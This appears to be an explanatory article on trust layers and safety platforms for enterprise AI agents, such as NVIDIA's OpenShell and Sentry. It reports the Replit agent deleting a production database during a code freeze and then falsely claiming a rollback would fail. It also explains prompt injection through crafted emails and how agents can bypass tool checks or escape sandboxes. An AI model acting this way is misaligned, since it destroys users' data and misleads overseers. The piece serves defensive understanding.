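# Trust layers and safety platforms for enterprise AI agents: what they promise and how to test whether they work

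## What is a trust layer for AI agents, and what is it meant to prevent?

A trust layer for AI agents is a set of controls and records that sits between an agent and the systems it can affect, so that other people can rely on the agent's actions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on what they return. Companies now let agents read files, answer customers and make payments, and software firms, chip makers and industry groups have begun to sell or publish trust layers for them. The term is older than most of these products and used to have a narrower meaning.

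### Inside an agent: one support ticket

NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang describes an agent as a model plus a harness, according to GamesBeat's *Enterprise software companies partner to use Nvidia Agent Toolkit*. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools. A model on its own only produces text, so it cannot take actions such as refunding a customer. When its text includes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool.

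Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle support tickets, and a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness combines the retailer's standing instructions (refund up to $100, pass anything larger to a person), the customer's message and a list of tools into one long text for the model. The model requests an order lookup. The harness sends the request to the order database with a credential (a password, key or token that proves the caller may use the system), then adds the database's reply to the text. Next the model requests the delivery record through a tool that belongs to the parcel carrier. The harness reaches this tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents call tools published by other parties. The model reads the customer's attached receipt and requests a refund of $60. The payment system receives a well-formed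 call with a valid credential and pays. The model drafts an apology, and the harness sends it and closes the ticket.

No person reviewed the refund before the money moved. The payment system checked the credential, but a credential only shows that the caller is allowed to request refunds. No step checked whether the retailer would have wanted this refund.

Harm can enter this chain in several places. The receipt might contain text that the customer would overlook but the model would read, directing the agent to do something other than handle the complaint. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads redirect it away from its user's task. It works because the model receives the retailer's instructions and the receipt as the same kind of input. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of the start-up Aim Security, called this mixing of trusted and untrusted data "the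 basic design flaw" of agents (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Anyone who has taken control of the carrier's tool could also use it to feed the agent instructions or false delivery records.

Other failures can happen without an intruder. The customer might write "cancel everything", meaning the two items in her order, and the agent might close her account. Or the refund tool might return an error, and the agent, trying to finish the job, might send her a gift card that nobody authorised. Cases of this second kind are a major part of NVIDIA's argument for outside controls. *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the company's view that agents stray when they meet a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or undefined instructions, and that long tasks add to the risk.

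Excess permissions make all of this worse. The retailer might have given the agent a database credential that can delete orders as well as read them, perhaps because it was the one available. That credential causes no harm by itself, but it increases the damage that any other mistake can do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly reported agent events, calls agent failures "system failures", in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. A company can therefore often prevent harm without changing the model, and trust layers depend on this.

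### A deleted database and a leaking assistant

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. The project was under a code freeze, meaning nobody was allowed to change the live system. According to Lemkin's account in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the live production database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data by hand.

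Nobody had attacked the agent. When Lemkin questioned it, it generated an apology that mentioned panic, but this is poor evidence because the same agent had given him a false answer about the rollback. Wang and colleagues point out that such a deletion could come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each would call for a different fix. They note that the agent held credentials for the production system, and that its task appeared to require altering the database even though its instructions forbade any changes. The reported cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

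To test that cause, Wang and colleagues ran a controlled replication by rebuilding the incident in a test environment, alongside a copy that lacked only the suspected cause. The software's tests ran against the production database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. The result shows that a shared database is enough to produce this harm, but it doesn't establish that this is what happened to Lemkin, because the researchers could not see Replit's logs and did not rerun the original session.

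Replit's own remedies fit the same diagnosis, since none relies on the model becoming more careful. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. As far as the reports go, the agent had received the freeze as text in its instructions, and it held credentials that let it violate the freeze. A trust layer would turn the freeze into a policy, a machine-readable rule that sets what an agent may access or do. It would then apply runtime enforcement, which means checking the agent's action against the policy while the agent runs and before the action takes effect. If such a check had stopped the deletion, Lemkin would have had a near miss, an action that would have caused harm if it had not been blocked, reversed, or made harmless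 by luck.

The other event came a month earlier, in June 2025, when Aim Security disclosed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak internal data to an outsider. This one involved an adversary, at least in the demonstration, and the assistant was worth attacking because it had access to the user's mail and documents. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open or click anything in the email, though Kumar and colleagues note that the retrieval took place during a Copilot session the user had started. Aim had found the flaw in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, more problems surfaced in May, and the full repair took about five months, as The Decoder also reported. Gruss told Goldman that this was on the very high side. Microsoft stated that no customers were affected, and Kumar and colleagues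 found no documented harm to any. Aim sells protection against such flaws, so it had reason to stress the severity of this one, but Microsoft accepted the finding and changed its product.

Only the Replit deletion is an incident in the strict sense, an event in which an agent's action caused real harm. The Copilot finding was a demonstrated weakness. Kumar and colleagues open their paper with these same two events to make that distinction, and they object to calling both "incidents" without separating them. Wang and colleagues, however, count demonstrations on shipped products as agent incidents, so totals from different collections are not directly comparable.

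The events also differ in which controls could have helped. A filter that looks for hidden instructions at least targets the right problem in the Copilot case, but it would have found nothing in the Replit case, which involved no hidden instruction. The Replit deletion is a no-attacker failure, meaning harm that an agent causes while pursuing its assigned task, with nobody attacking it. Most of the real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected is of this type. Separate databases would not have helped in the Copilot case, because Copilot's access to the user's mail was legitimate and was the reason for having Copilot.

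### From masking data to limiting actions

Salesforce (2023), which sells software for managing customer relations, brought the phrase "trust layer" into business software on 12 June 2023, when it announced the Einstein GPT Trust Layer. The product, part of a package of tools for drafting sales emails, chat replies and case summaries, would have addressed neither event. Salesforce described a "trust gap" in which business leaders wanted the new models but worried about invented answers, toxic output, bias and, above all, what would happen to their customers' data once it reached another company's model.

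Salesforce's trust layer mostly protects the data sent to AI models, through masking and limits on retention. *Data Masking with Models API*, from Salesforce, describes how software detects sensitive values in a prompt, such as names or card numbers, and replaces them with placeholders. The model uses the placeholders in its response, and the layer restores the real values before the user sees the text. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* describes agreements under which model providers such as OpenAI keep none of the data, so this protection depends on the provider honouring the contract. The layer also scores text for toxicity and keeps an audit trail. In the version for Tableau, Salesforce's data-analysis product, the trail holds prompts, responses and "trust signals" such as the toxicity scores.

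All of this protects or records text. That was reasonable for a tool that drafted emails, because a person would normally read the draft before sending it. Salesforce recommends that a human check each response in most uses, and it tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for what they pass on. The reader was in effect the last control, and an agent that issues refunds has no such reader unless somebody adds one.

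Salesforce now also uses the name for agents. The introductory lesson in its training material is titled *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, after the company's agent product, although the text still mostly refers to the Einstein Trust Layer. According to the lesson, data masking for language models is currently turned off for agents. Agents therefore lack the protection most closely tied to the original idea, and a customer who sends personal data through an agent to an outside model depends on the retention agreement instead.

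Other companies meanwhile began to use the language of trust for controls on what agents can do. Describing its work with the business-software firm SAP, NVIDIA wrote that the move from assistants to autonomous agents "changes the trust equation", because an agent that can alter business records without review at every step needs boundaries, policy enforcement and an audit trail. On 28 September 2026 it launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, after several AI developers had disclosed that their agents broke out of test environments, including in the July breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. "We need to build this trust layer for agents," NVIDIA (2026) wrote. Huang also linked the launch to trust, saying that "safety is how trust is earned", the Free Press Journal reported.

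NVIDIA explains the idea by comparing agents to web pages. Early web pages could run harmful code on a visitor's computer, so browsers began opening each page in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. This meant nobody had to trust web developers to behave well. NVIDIA argues that agents likewise need controls that are independent of the agent, and its platform provides such a sandbox through software called OpenShell.

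The comparison with the browser sandbox works well for isolation but less well for authority. A web page can work without the visitor's files, so the browser can block its access to nearly everything. An agent needs access to the company's files and accounts to be useful. Replit's agent needed a database to work on, and the retailer's agent has to be able to pay refunds. A trust layer must therefore separate good actions from bad ones within the access the agent legitimately has, and the browser sandbox is a much less useful model for doing that.

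### What the platforms promise

Across the current platforms the promises come down to four, and a given product may make only some of them.

- Limits on action: the platform keeps an agent from reaching data, tools or networks, or from taking steps, that its policy does not allow, whatever the model outputs.
- Known identity: any system that an agent contacts can establish which agent is calling and on whose behalf.
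- Reliable records: the platform keeps an account of what the agent received and did that other people can check and that nobody can quietly rewrite.
- Outside certification: a party other than the vendor and its customer examines the agent or its controls against a stated standard and vouches for the result.

Some platforms support identity and records with attestation, which is signed evidence of which software ran and where. This evidence is often rooted in hardware. Only limits on an agent's actions can stop a harmful step directly. Identity checks help when the caller is an impostor, but in both 2025 events the program that acted was the one its owner had given access. Records mostly help afterwards, in repairing damage and working out who was responsible. A certificate can make the other promises more believable if the examiner tested the right things.

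They all offer assurance, meaning grounds for confidence in a claim about a system, given to someone who cannot inspect it fully. How good those grounds are depends on the difference between trusted and trustworthy, which the marketing tends to blur. A system is trusted if people rely on it, but trustworthy only if they are right to. Lemkin at first trusted the agent's answer about the rollback, which was not trustworthy, and later told Fortune that he would have challenged it had he known what he knows now. A company can also leave a trustworthy system unused because it cannot tell that the system is trustworthy.

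A famous name or a long list of customers or partners is evidence that people trust a platform, but it doesn't show that the platform is safe. The Free Press Journal noted that NVIDIA also sells the chips that fuel the race it now promises to make safer. In a SiliconANGLE guest column, *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026), Renee Davis argues that buyers should ask what evidence a system produces and whether somebody independent can verify it, and that "Which platform should we trust?" is increasingly the wrong question. Her questions are better, but they address only part of the problem, because even a perfect, tamper-proof log of the Replit session would have recorded the database's deletion without preventing it.

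To judge whether reliance on a platform is justified, one would need to know how often agents cause harm with it and without it. This requires counting incidents and measuring exposure, the amount of agent activity (deployments, tasks or actions) over which they occurred, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks is a much worse record than ten in a billion. It also requires counting false blocks, the legitimate actions that a control stops. A layer that refused every refund would prevent fraudulent refunds, but it would also block all the legitimate ones, making it useless to the retailer.

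## Who is building these platforms, and what does joining one commit a company to?

Four kinds of organisation are building trust layers for agents: vendors that gather partners around their own products, industry alliances, non-profit foundations that host shared software, and standards bodies. Many large companies take part in several of these. Joining commits them to very little. Judging by the announcements, members offer code, connect their products or help with drafting, and firm requirements apply only to products that seek a certificate. No member has to apply the controls to its own agents or report the harm those agents cause.

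### Vendor-led ecosystems

NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026 and said over 100 organisations were working with the platform's technologies. The platform includes OpenShell, which provides the sandbox and enforces policy, and Sentry, a separate monitor that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField processors and can cut off an agent trying to leave its bounds.

A company doesn't need to become a partner to use OpenShell. Its Apache licence lets any firm build the software into a product without negotiating with NVIDIA, according to *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum. In November NVIDIA handed OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit within the Linux Foundation (*Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов*, from the Russian technology site iXBT,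 2026). Sentry and the wider platform stayed with NVIDIA.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' internal workflows, has set stricter terms for its governance alliance. According to The Paypers, the 11 founding members include the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, the chip maker NVIDIA, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), the payments company Stripe and the identity software maker Okta. The other five are Cisco, HiddenLayer, Kong, WitnessAI and Zenity. All 11 will work with ServiceNow's Super Intelligence Control Tower, a console from which a company can find, watch and restrict the AI it uses. For example, when ServiceNow's software flags an agent for containment, Okta's software can refuse the agent's requests for new access tokens.

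Some partners build products for the console with ServiceNow. Pre-integrated products must pass ServiceNow's qualification and certification, and ServiceNow sells some joint offerings itself. This gives partners access to ServiceNow's customers, but ServiceNow controls the console, the qualification and certification process, and part of the sales channel.

As The Paypers describes them, these requirements apply to products and would not govern how Anthropic or OpenAI run agents inside their own companies, although models from both had attacked real targets during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

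Some vendors run smaller programmes. Entrust, an identity-security company, has opened an Agentic AI Trust Accelerator in which selected customers and partners try out ways to identify and authorise agents, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance and its incident exchange

NVIDIA and 36 other organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open tools for protecting software and agents. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* noted at the time that the group had announced no integrated platform, reference architecture or release schedule. It had a collection of tools from its members, several of which predated the alliance. HPE brought its work on SPIFFE and SPIRE, two projects that give software cryptographic identities.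 Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing authorisation rules, and Red Hat contributed a tool that maps written governance requirements to the rules applied while an agent runs, as InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) describes.

InfoCom also gives one of the few performance figures for these contributions. CrowdStrike, a security company, adapted a small NVIDIA model to write search queries for its log-analysis product and reported 96% accuracy in internal tests. The figure measures how well the model writes queries, not how often agents cause harm.

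On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which had been a partner since the launch. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports the foundation's view that its neutral governance will speed up work on a shared, open set of security tools. Membership is open to companies, researchers and governments, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites them to contribute tools, work on common standards and help shape guidance for regulators. A company might join only to help shape that guidance, whatever it does about its own agents.

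OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed out of the alliance at the start, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside at the time of that move. The alliance promotes tools for controlling agents as well as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he declined to join because such models could be used as weapons, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all models. His objection didn't extend to NVIDIA's agent controls, and two months later Anthropic was among the named partners of the Open Agent Safety Platform. Absence from the alliance is therefore poor evidence that a company opposes controls on agents.

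The alliance's main proposal so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft framework opened for public comment on 4 August. A company whose agent had caused an incident or a near miss would report it in confidence. The exchange would warn anyone affected, look for control failures that recur across companies, and publish guidance. If Replit had reported its deleted database this way, the exchange might have advised other firms to separate development data from live data without revealing whose database had been lost. According to Digital Magazin's *SAFE Working Group*, the Linux Foundation modelled SAFE on NASA's voluntary, confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems.

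Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. He also argued that existing systems for disclosing software flaws are poorly suited to agents, because when an agent misuses its access, there is often no flaw to patch.

SAFE would depend on goodwill, because the draft puts learning ahead of blame or enforcement and a company with an embarrassing failure could keep quiet. Confidentiality should make reporting easier, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the guidance works. The draft calls for independent governance in which no single vendor can control what the exchange finds, which addresses the worry that NVIDIA might. Staff from NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat helped write the first version.

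### Foundations and standards bodies

The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects on behalf of companies that often compete, now hosts much of this work, including the alliance and, through CNCF, OpenShell. In December 2025 it set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, contributed by Anthropic, and projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Linux Foundation has also taken in TRACE, a specification for verifiable evidence about AI workloads as they run. Moving a project to a foundation stops its original sponsor from setting the rules alone, but it places no obligations on the companies that use the software.

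Standards bodies develop specifications that different companies can build into their products. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords), has formed a working group on agents with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, describes its subject as a "missing trust layer", because websites assume that a person is at the keyboard and an agent breaks that assumption. The group wants to give users a phishing-resistant way to authorise an agent's actions, and to give services a way to check that an agent acts for a given user.

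FIDO's payments group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. It is starting from designs that Google and Mastercard contributed, and both companies have a stake in the result. FIDO can hold products to its specifications through certification programmes that test whether an implementation meets them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is at an earlier stage. Its new focus group on trust and identity treats identifying an agent as a separate question from whether that agent can be expected to stay within its approved limits. Biometric Update reports that the group plans to produce reference architectures and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously. Its first meeting was due in Paris in November 2026 and its second in Geneva in January 2027. In the United States, the National Institute of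 Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

| Body | Date | Governance | Outputs | Binding duties | Published measure of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform | 28 September 2026 | NVIDIA; CNCF has hosted OpenShell since November | OpenShell code; Sentry reference design | None known | Counts of partners and code changes |
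| ServiceNow's governance alliance | Date not given | ServiceNow | Products that work with its Control Tower | Pre-integrated products must pass ServiceNow's tests | None known |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 27 July 2026 | Linux Foundation since 2 September | Members' tools; SAFE draft | None known | Count of members |
| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | Linux Foundation | Shared projects, including MCP | None known | None known |
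| FIDO Alliance's agent work | Date not given | Working groups chaired by member companies | Specifications in preparation | Certified products must meet the specification | None known |
| ITU focus group | First meeting due November 2026 | ITU, through its Study Group 17 | Planned frameworks and benchmarks | None known | None known |
| NIST initiative | Early 2026 | US government | Standards work in progress | None; voluntary | None known |

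The last column contains only counts of activity. None of these organizations is known to have published rates of harm with and without its controls.

### What a partner count means

NVIDIA's figure of over 100 organisations covers many kinds of work. Its September list includes consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, robot makers, power companies, banks, and firms that sell servers and cloud computing. Some are customers, but many sell products or services of their own that work with the platform. Four of the named partners show how much the work varies:

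- Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents keep the program that directs the agent on a separate server from the sandbox where the agent's work runs. Integrations with OpenShell and BlueField let customers restrict what the agent can reach from that sandbox.
- Salesforce and NVIDIA have connected OpenShell to Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service. Staff can see what agents are doing there, and can approve or reject their requests for more permissions.
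- SAP is embedding OpenShell in the software that runs agents built with its Joule Studio, and is contributing engineering work.
- SpaceXAI is using the platform for Cursor coding agents and its Grok models.

Of these four descriptions, only Anthropic's mentions both OpenShell and the processor Sentry runs on. NVIDIA did not say how many customers run both layers or how many agents and tasks those layers cover.

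The list also changed quickly. In September it left out OpenAI, AMD, Google, Intel and Meta. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* attributed the absences to competition in AI chips. That explanation looked weaker in October, when NVIDIA announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a blueprint that combines OpenShell with NVIDIA processors, and named OpenAI, Google Cloud and Meta among those working with it.

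It is hard to tell how much OpenAI had agreed to. IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) reports that companies can run agents from OpenAI and other model builders on OpenShell. It adds that NVIDIA is working with model builders on research deployments, but doesn't name the builders. Ashley had already written in March that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran inside OpenShell without modification, so the October listing may reflect compatibility as much as any new commitment.

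On 1 December NVIDIA used stronger language, announcing that US technology leaders had "adopted" OpenShell. It named CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. Other announcements show that adoption could include work still in progress. In *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, a post on NVIDIA's blog that day, Delgado (2026) wrote that OpenShell "is coming to" a Perplexity computer and a ServiceNow desktop agent. CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it was bringing its "kill switch" for agents to OpenShell, but described other parts of the integration as planned, including the sensor that would watch an agent's processes and files.

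The number of organisations involved rose over the same period. In November iXBT reported that more than 100 organisations were using OpenShell and that contributors had made over 10,000 changes to its code. In December NVIDIA wrote of "hundreds" of organisations building with it, contributing code or developing extensions. The Open Secure AI Alliance had grown even faster, from 37 founding partners to over 120 members in about a week. People can join a mailing list or test an extension in an afternoon, and such fast growth suggests that joining the alliance also takes little effort.

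A company that already uses CrowdStrike's security software and SAP's business software can learn from partner lists that the pieces are meant to work together. The lists are much weaker evidence of protection. Ashley named third-party security audits and working deployments in regulated industries as the two missing proofs that OpenShell was ready for large companies. In October, the banks BBVA and Santander were still working with NVIDIA to "explore" the reference architecture, according to IT-Online, which falls short of the deployments Ashley asked for.

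### What "open" covers, and whom it serves

Supporters of open ecosystems make three main arguments. Outsiders can inspect open software for mistakes. Companies that share tools can also share what they learn from attacks and failures, so that a problem at one firm improves everyone's defences. And common formats let controls from different suppliers work together. The retailer's refund agent, for example, deals with a payment system and a parcel carrier as well as the retailer's own database. If each supplier had its own way of writing permissions, the retailer would have to write the $100 refund limit several times and keep every version consistent.

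The argument that open code can be inspected is the easiest to overstate, because someone still has to inspect it. The outside audits Ashley wanted therefore matter even for open software. Sharing lessons works only if companies are willing to report their failures, and SAFE is still a draft.

The main worry about these ecosystems is that they steer buyers towards the sponsor's products. Ashley, whose firm discloses that it works with many technology companies, broadly favours OpenShell but warns that if it becomes the standard place to run agents, NVIDIA will control the governance boundary even for agents built on competitors' models. NVIDIA has a product for each level of its reference architecture. Jensen Huang summarised this as "agents can think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField", all of which are NVIDIA hardware. Giving OpenShell away makes commercial sense if it helps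 to sell that hardware.

NVIDIA replies that customers can choose the parts they want and run OpenShell on other companies' equipment. In September it announced that developers can extend the software to Arm and Intel processors, and the October architecture can run on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The transfers to the Linux Foundation and CNCF address the worry more directly, because they take formal control of the alliance and of OpenShell away from NVIDIA. ServiceNow's president, Amit Zavery, defends his company's alliance similarly. He argues that no single product can watch every point where agents might cause trouble, so governing them requires partners on an open platform.

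How far these replies succeed depends on what is open in each case:

- OpenShell has open code and, since November, a foundation to govern it. This is the strongest case, although NVIDIA could keep a good deal of influence if its engineers go on doing most of the work.
- Sentry depends on NVIDIA hardware. HotHardware reported at the launch that it was available only on NVIDIA's own servers, so the "open" in the platform's name does not extend to the monitor that NVIDIA presents as out of the agent's reach.
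- The Open Secure AI Alliance has open membership and drafts its proposals in public. Its members' tools come under their own licences, and reports to SAFE would be confidential.
- ServiceNow's platform is open to other companies' products once they have passed its tests. ServiceNow still runs the console and decides what qualifies.
- FIDO aims for open specifications, which rival companies could implement in their own products. Its members write them.

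A buyer can test the difference by asking what would still work after switching suppliers. A company that moved its agents from NVIDIA's servers to Intel-based ones could keep OpenShell and its policies, perhaps with some engineering work. On the terms HotHardware described, it would lose Sentry and need another way to catch an agent that got past the software.

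## How does a platform keep an agent within its permissions?

A platform keeps an agent within its permissions by placing a separate program between the agent and everything it can reach. That program refuses any request the policy does not allow. Designers moved the check there because rules inside the model or the harness proved easy to get around.

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to write the rule into its instructions, as the retailer did with its $100 refund limit. The model would usually comply, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that instructions only make violations less likely and include no mechanism to stop them.

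Developers can also put the check in the harness, which could refuse a $500 refund however the model words the request. This is much stronger than a prompt as long as the agent can act only through the tools on its list. But an agent that can write and run code can act without those tools. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email, bypassing the email tool that carries the checks.

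When NVIDIA introduced OpenShell in March 2026, it argued that developers could reliably get only two of the three things they want from an agent: safety, capability and autonomy. An agent without the right tools can't finish the job, one that needs constant approval takes up a person's day, and one with full access ends up policing itself. To avoid relying on the agent to police itself, OpenShell enforces its rules in the environment where the agent runs, so a rule holds whatever the model outputs. NVIDIA claims that even a compromised agent cannot override these rules, but this is true only while the enforcing software has no flaw that the agent can exploit.

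### The four parts of OpenShell

The platform first places each agent in its own sandbox, where the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which files and networks the agent can use and blocks attempts to gain administrator rights. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, these controls also apply to any code the agent generates and runs, and to any other programs it starts.

Each sandbox has a supervisor, a program that compares every outbound request with the policy. It can check which program is sending the request, where the request is going, and what it asks the receiving service to do. For some common kinds of traffic, including ordinary web requests and MCP calls, it can let an agent read from a service but block it from making changes there. The supervisor also holds the agent's real credentials.

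NVIDIA's descriptions differ on how separate the supervisor is from the sandbox. In documentation from June 2026, NVIDIA places the supervisor inside each sandbox workload, where it starts first and launches the agent with reduced privileges. In an October blog post, NVIDIA (2026) wrote that it runs "completely separate to the sandbox". The design may have changed, or NVIDIA may use "sandbox" for different things in the two texts. A buyer should find out which, because if the supervisor shares a kernel with the agent, an agent that exploited a kernel flaw might get past both the sandbox and the supervisor.

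The gateway manages many sandboxes from one place. It stores the policies, controls which teams may use which services, and sends each supervisor its settings. If a supervisor can't refresh its settings, it keeps using the last ones that worked. This is safer than letting the agent run unchecked, but a permission the operator has just withdrawn could stay in force until the connection returns.

The policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a boundary the operator has set.

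### Following a request through the checks

Suppose the retailer decides that its support agent should read tickets and write replies, but that only people should issue refunds. The same online service handles tickets and refunds, and its access token works for both, so giving the agent that token would also let it issue refunds.

An OpenShell policy is a text file with sections for files, processes and network connections, as NVIDIA's *Policy Schema* shows. The operator can also control which models the agent uses. The retailer's settings might look like this:

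| Area | Setting for the support agent | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the reply templates; write only to a temporary folder | No |
| Processes | Run without administrator rights | No |
| Network | Read tickets and post replies at the support service; refuse everything else | Yes |
| Model traffic | Use only the model the retailer has approved | Yes |

When the customer's complaint about her broken lamp arrives, the agent needs to read the ticket:

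1. The harness prepares a request to the support service. It doesn't have the real access token, so the request carries a stand-in.
2. The sandbox sends the request to the supervisor, because the agent has no other route to the network.
3. The supervisor compares the sending program, the destination and the requested operation with the policy. Reading a ticket is on the list.
4. The supervisor checks that the agent may use the retailer's token for this request. It then replaces the stand-in with the real token and forwards the request.
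5. The support service returns the ticket, and the harness adds it to the model's text.

If the model now submits a request for a $60 refund, the request goes to the same service but fails at the third step. The supervisor doesn't attach the real token, so the service never receives a valid refund request. Neither the customer's wording nor any hidden instruction in her receipt changes this.

Keeping the token away from the agent also stops an attacker from tricking the agent into revealing it. The attacker could still misuse whatever the policy allows. For example, this agent is allowed to post replies, so a hidden instruction could lead it to include another customer's address in one.

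An agent that can't issue the refund could also look for another way to satisfy the customer, such as a gift card. OpenShell denies access by default, so the gift card would fail too unless someone had allowed it. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions, because whoever writes the list would have to anticipate every substitute. The agent can propose a change to the policy, and a person decides whether to accept it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who faces many such requests under time pressure may start approving them without scrutiny.

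The supervisor can separate reads from writes only in traffic it can parse. NVIDIA lists web requests, MCP and GraphQL (a language for querying online services), but not direct database connections. If the support agent connected directly to a database, the retailer would be wise to give it a read-only account.

### What the policy prover establishes

A small change to a policy can allow more than its author intended. Suppose an employee wants the agent to label tickets by topic, and adds a rule that allows all changes at the support service. The rule would let the agent label tickets, but also issue refunds. If the retailer has set the boundary "no refunds by support agents", the prover can detect the conflict and show the reviewer a refund request as a concrete example of what the new rule would allow.

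Ordinary testing would catch this mistake only if someone thought to try a refund. A proof covers every action that the prover's model of the permissions can represent, including access that comes with a connected service. The prover is therefore most useful for large policies, whose rules can combine in ways a reviewer would miss.

The proof has two important limits. First, the boundary itself may be wrong. If the retailer meant to cap refunds at $100 but typed $1,000, the prover would confirm that a policy allowing $900 refunds stays within the boundary.

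The other limit is that the model of the system may be incomplete. Suppose the support service pays a refund automatically whenever a ticket receives the label "refund approved". The policy lets the agent label tickets, and the prover finds no permission to call the refund function. The proof is correct, but the agent can still cause a refund. To prevent this, someone would have to know about the automatic payment and include it in the model.

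### Sentry: a monitor on separate hardware

OpenShell's controls run as software on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that broke out of its sandbox might be able to interfere with them. NVIDIA addresses this with Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles network traffic. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* explains that Sentry works independently of the main operating system, so it should keep working even if an agent takes over the host.

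Help Net Security reports that in one of NVIDIA's server designs, the BlueField processor sits on the path between the agent and its model. This is a useful place to monitor the agent because the text the harness sends to the model contains much of the agent's recent history. According to Shivam in *Nvidia's AI safety platform will not take away agents' autonomy*, Sentry can inspect requests and responses. It can also take the agent's identity and permissions into account, and operators can add specialised AI models that look for unusual behaviour. When Sentry finds a violation, it can block access or cut off the agent's communications.

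NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary. No independent test supported that figure at launch. The figure also doesn't cover detection, which is the harder part of the problem. An agent that makes a harmful request within its permissions may never trigger the quarantine. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour, and notes that the result depends on how operators configure their policies. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* reports NVIDIA's claim that the platform could have stopped the breach, but a fast reaction time is not enough to support that claim.

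Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* notes that Sentry is optional. At launch, Sentry was part of a reference design, a blueprint that manufacturers and customers can build from. On 21 October NVIDIA announced that its OpenShell Reference Architecture, which includes Sentry, was available, but cautioned in the small print that many of the products and features described "remain in various stages". A customer would need to confirm which of Sentry's functions work on the hardware it plans to buy.

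### Checks inside the agent's own program

Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, makes a policy engine that checks an agent's actions. Before each step, the agent tells the engine what it is about to do and waits for a decision. The engine connects to several popular kits for building agents, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

A network supervisor might see only a request to post some text, whereas an engine connected to the harness can also learn that the agent has just read a confidential file. However, the agent might skip the call to the engine. Kaptein and colleagues consider a guarantee verifiable only under enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check. They acknowledge that an agent able to run its own code may find a way around the engine, and recommend sandboxing such agents.

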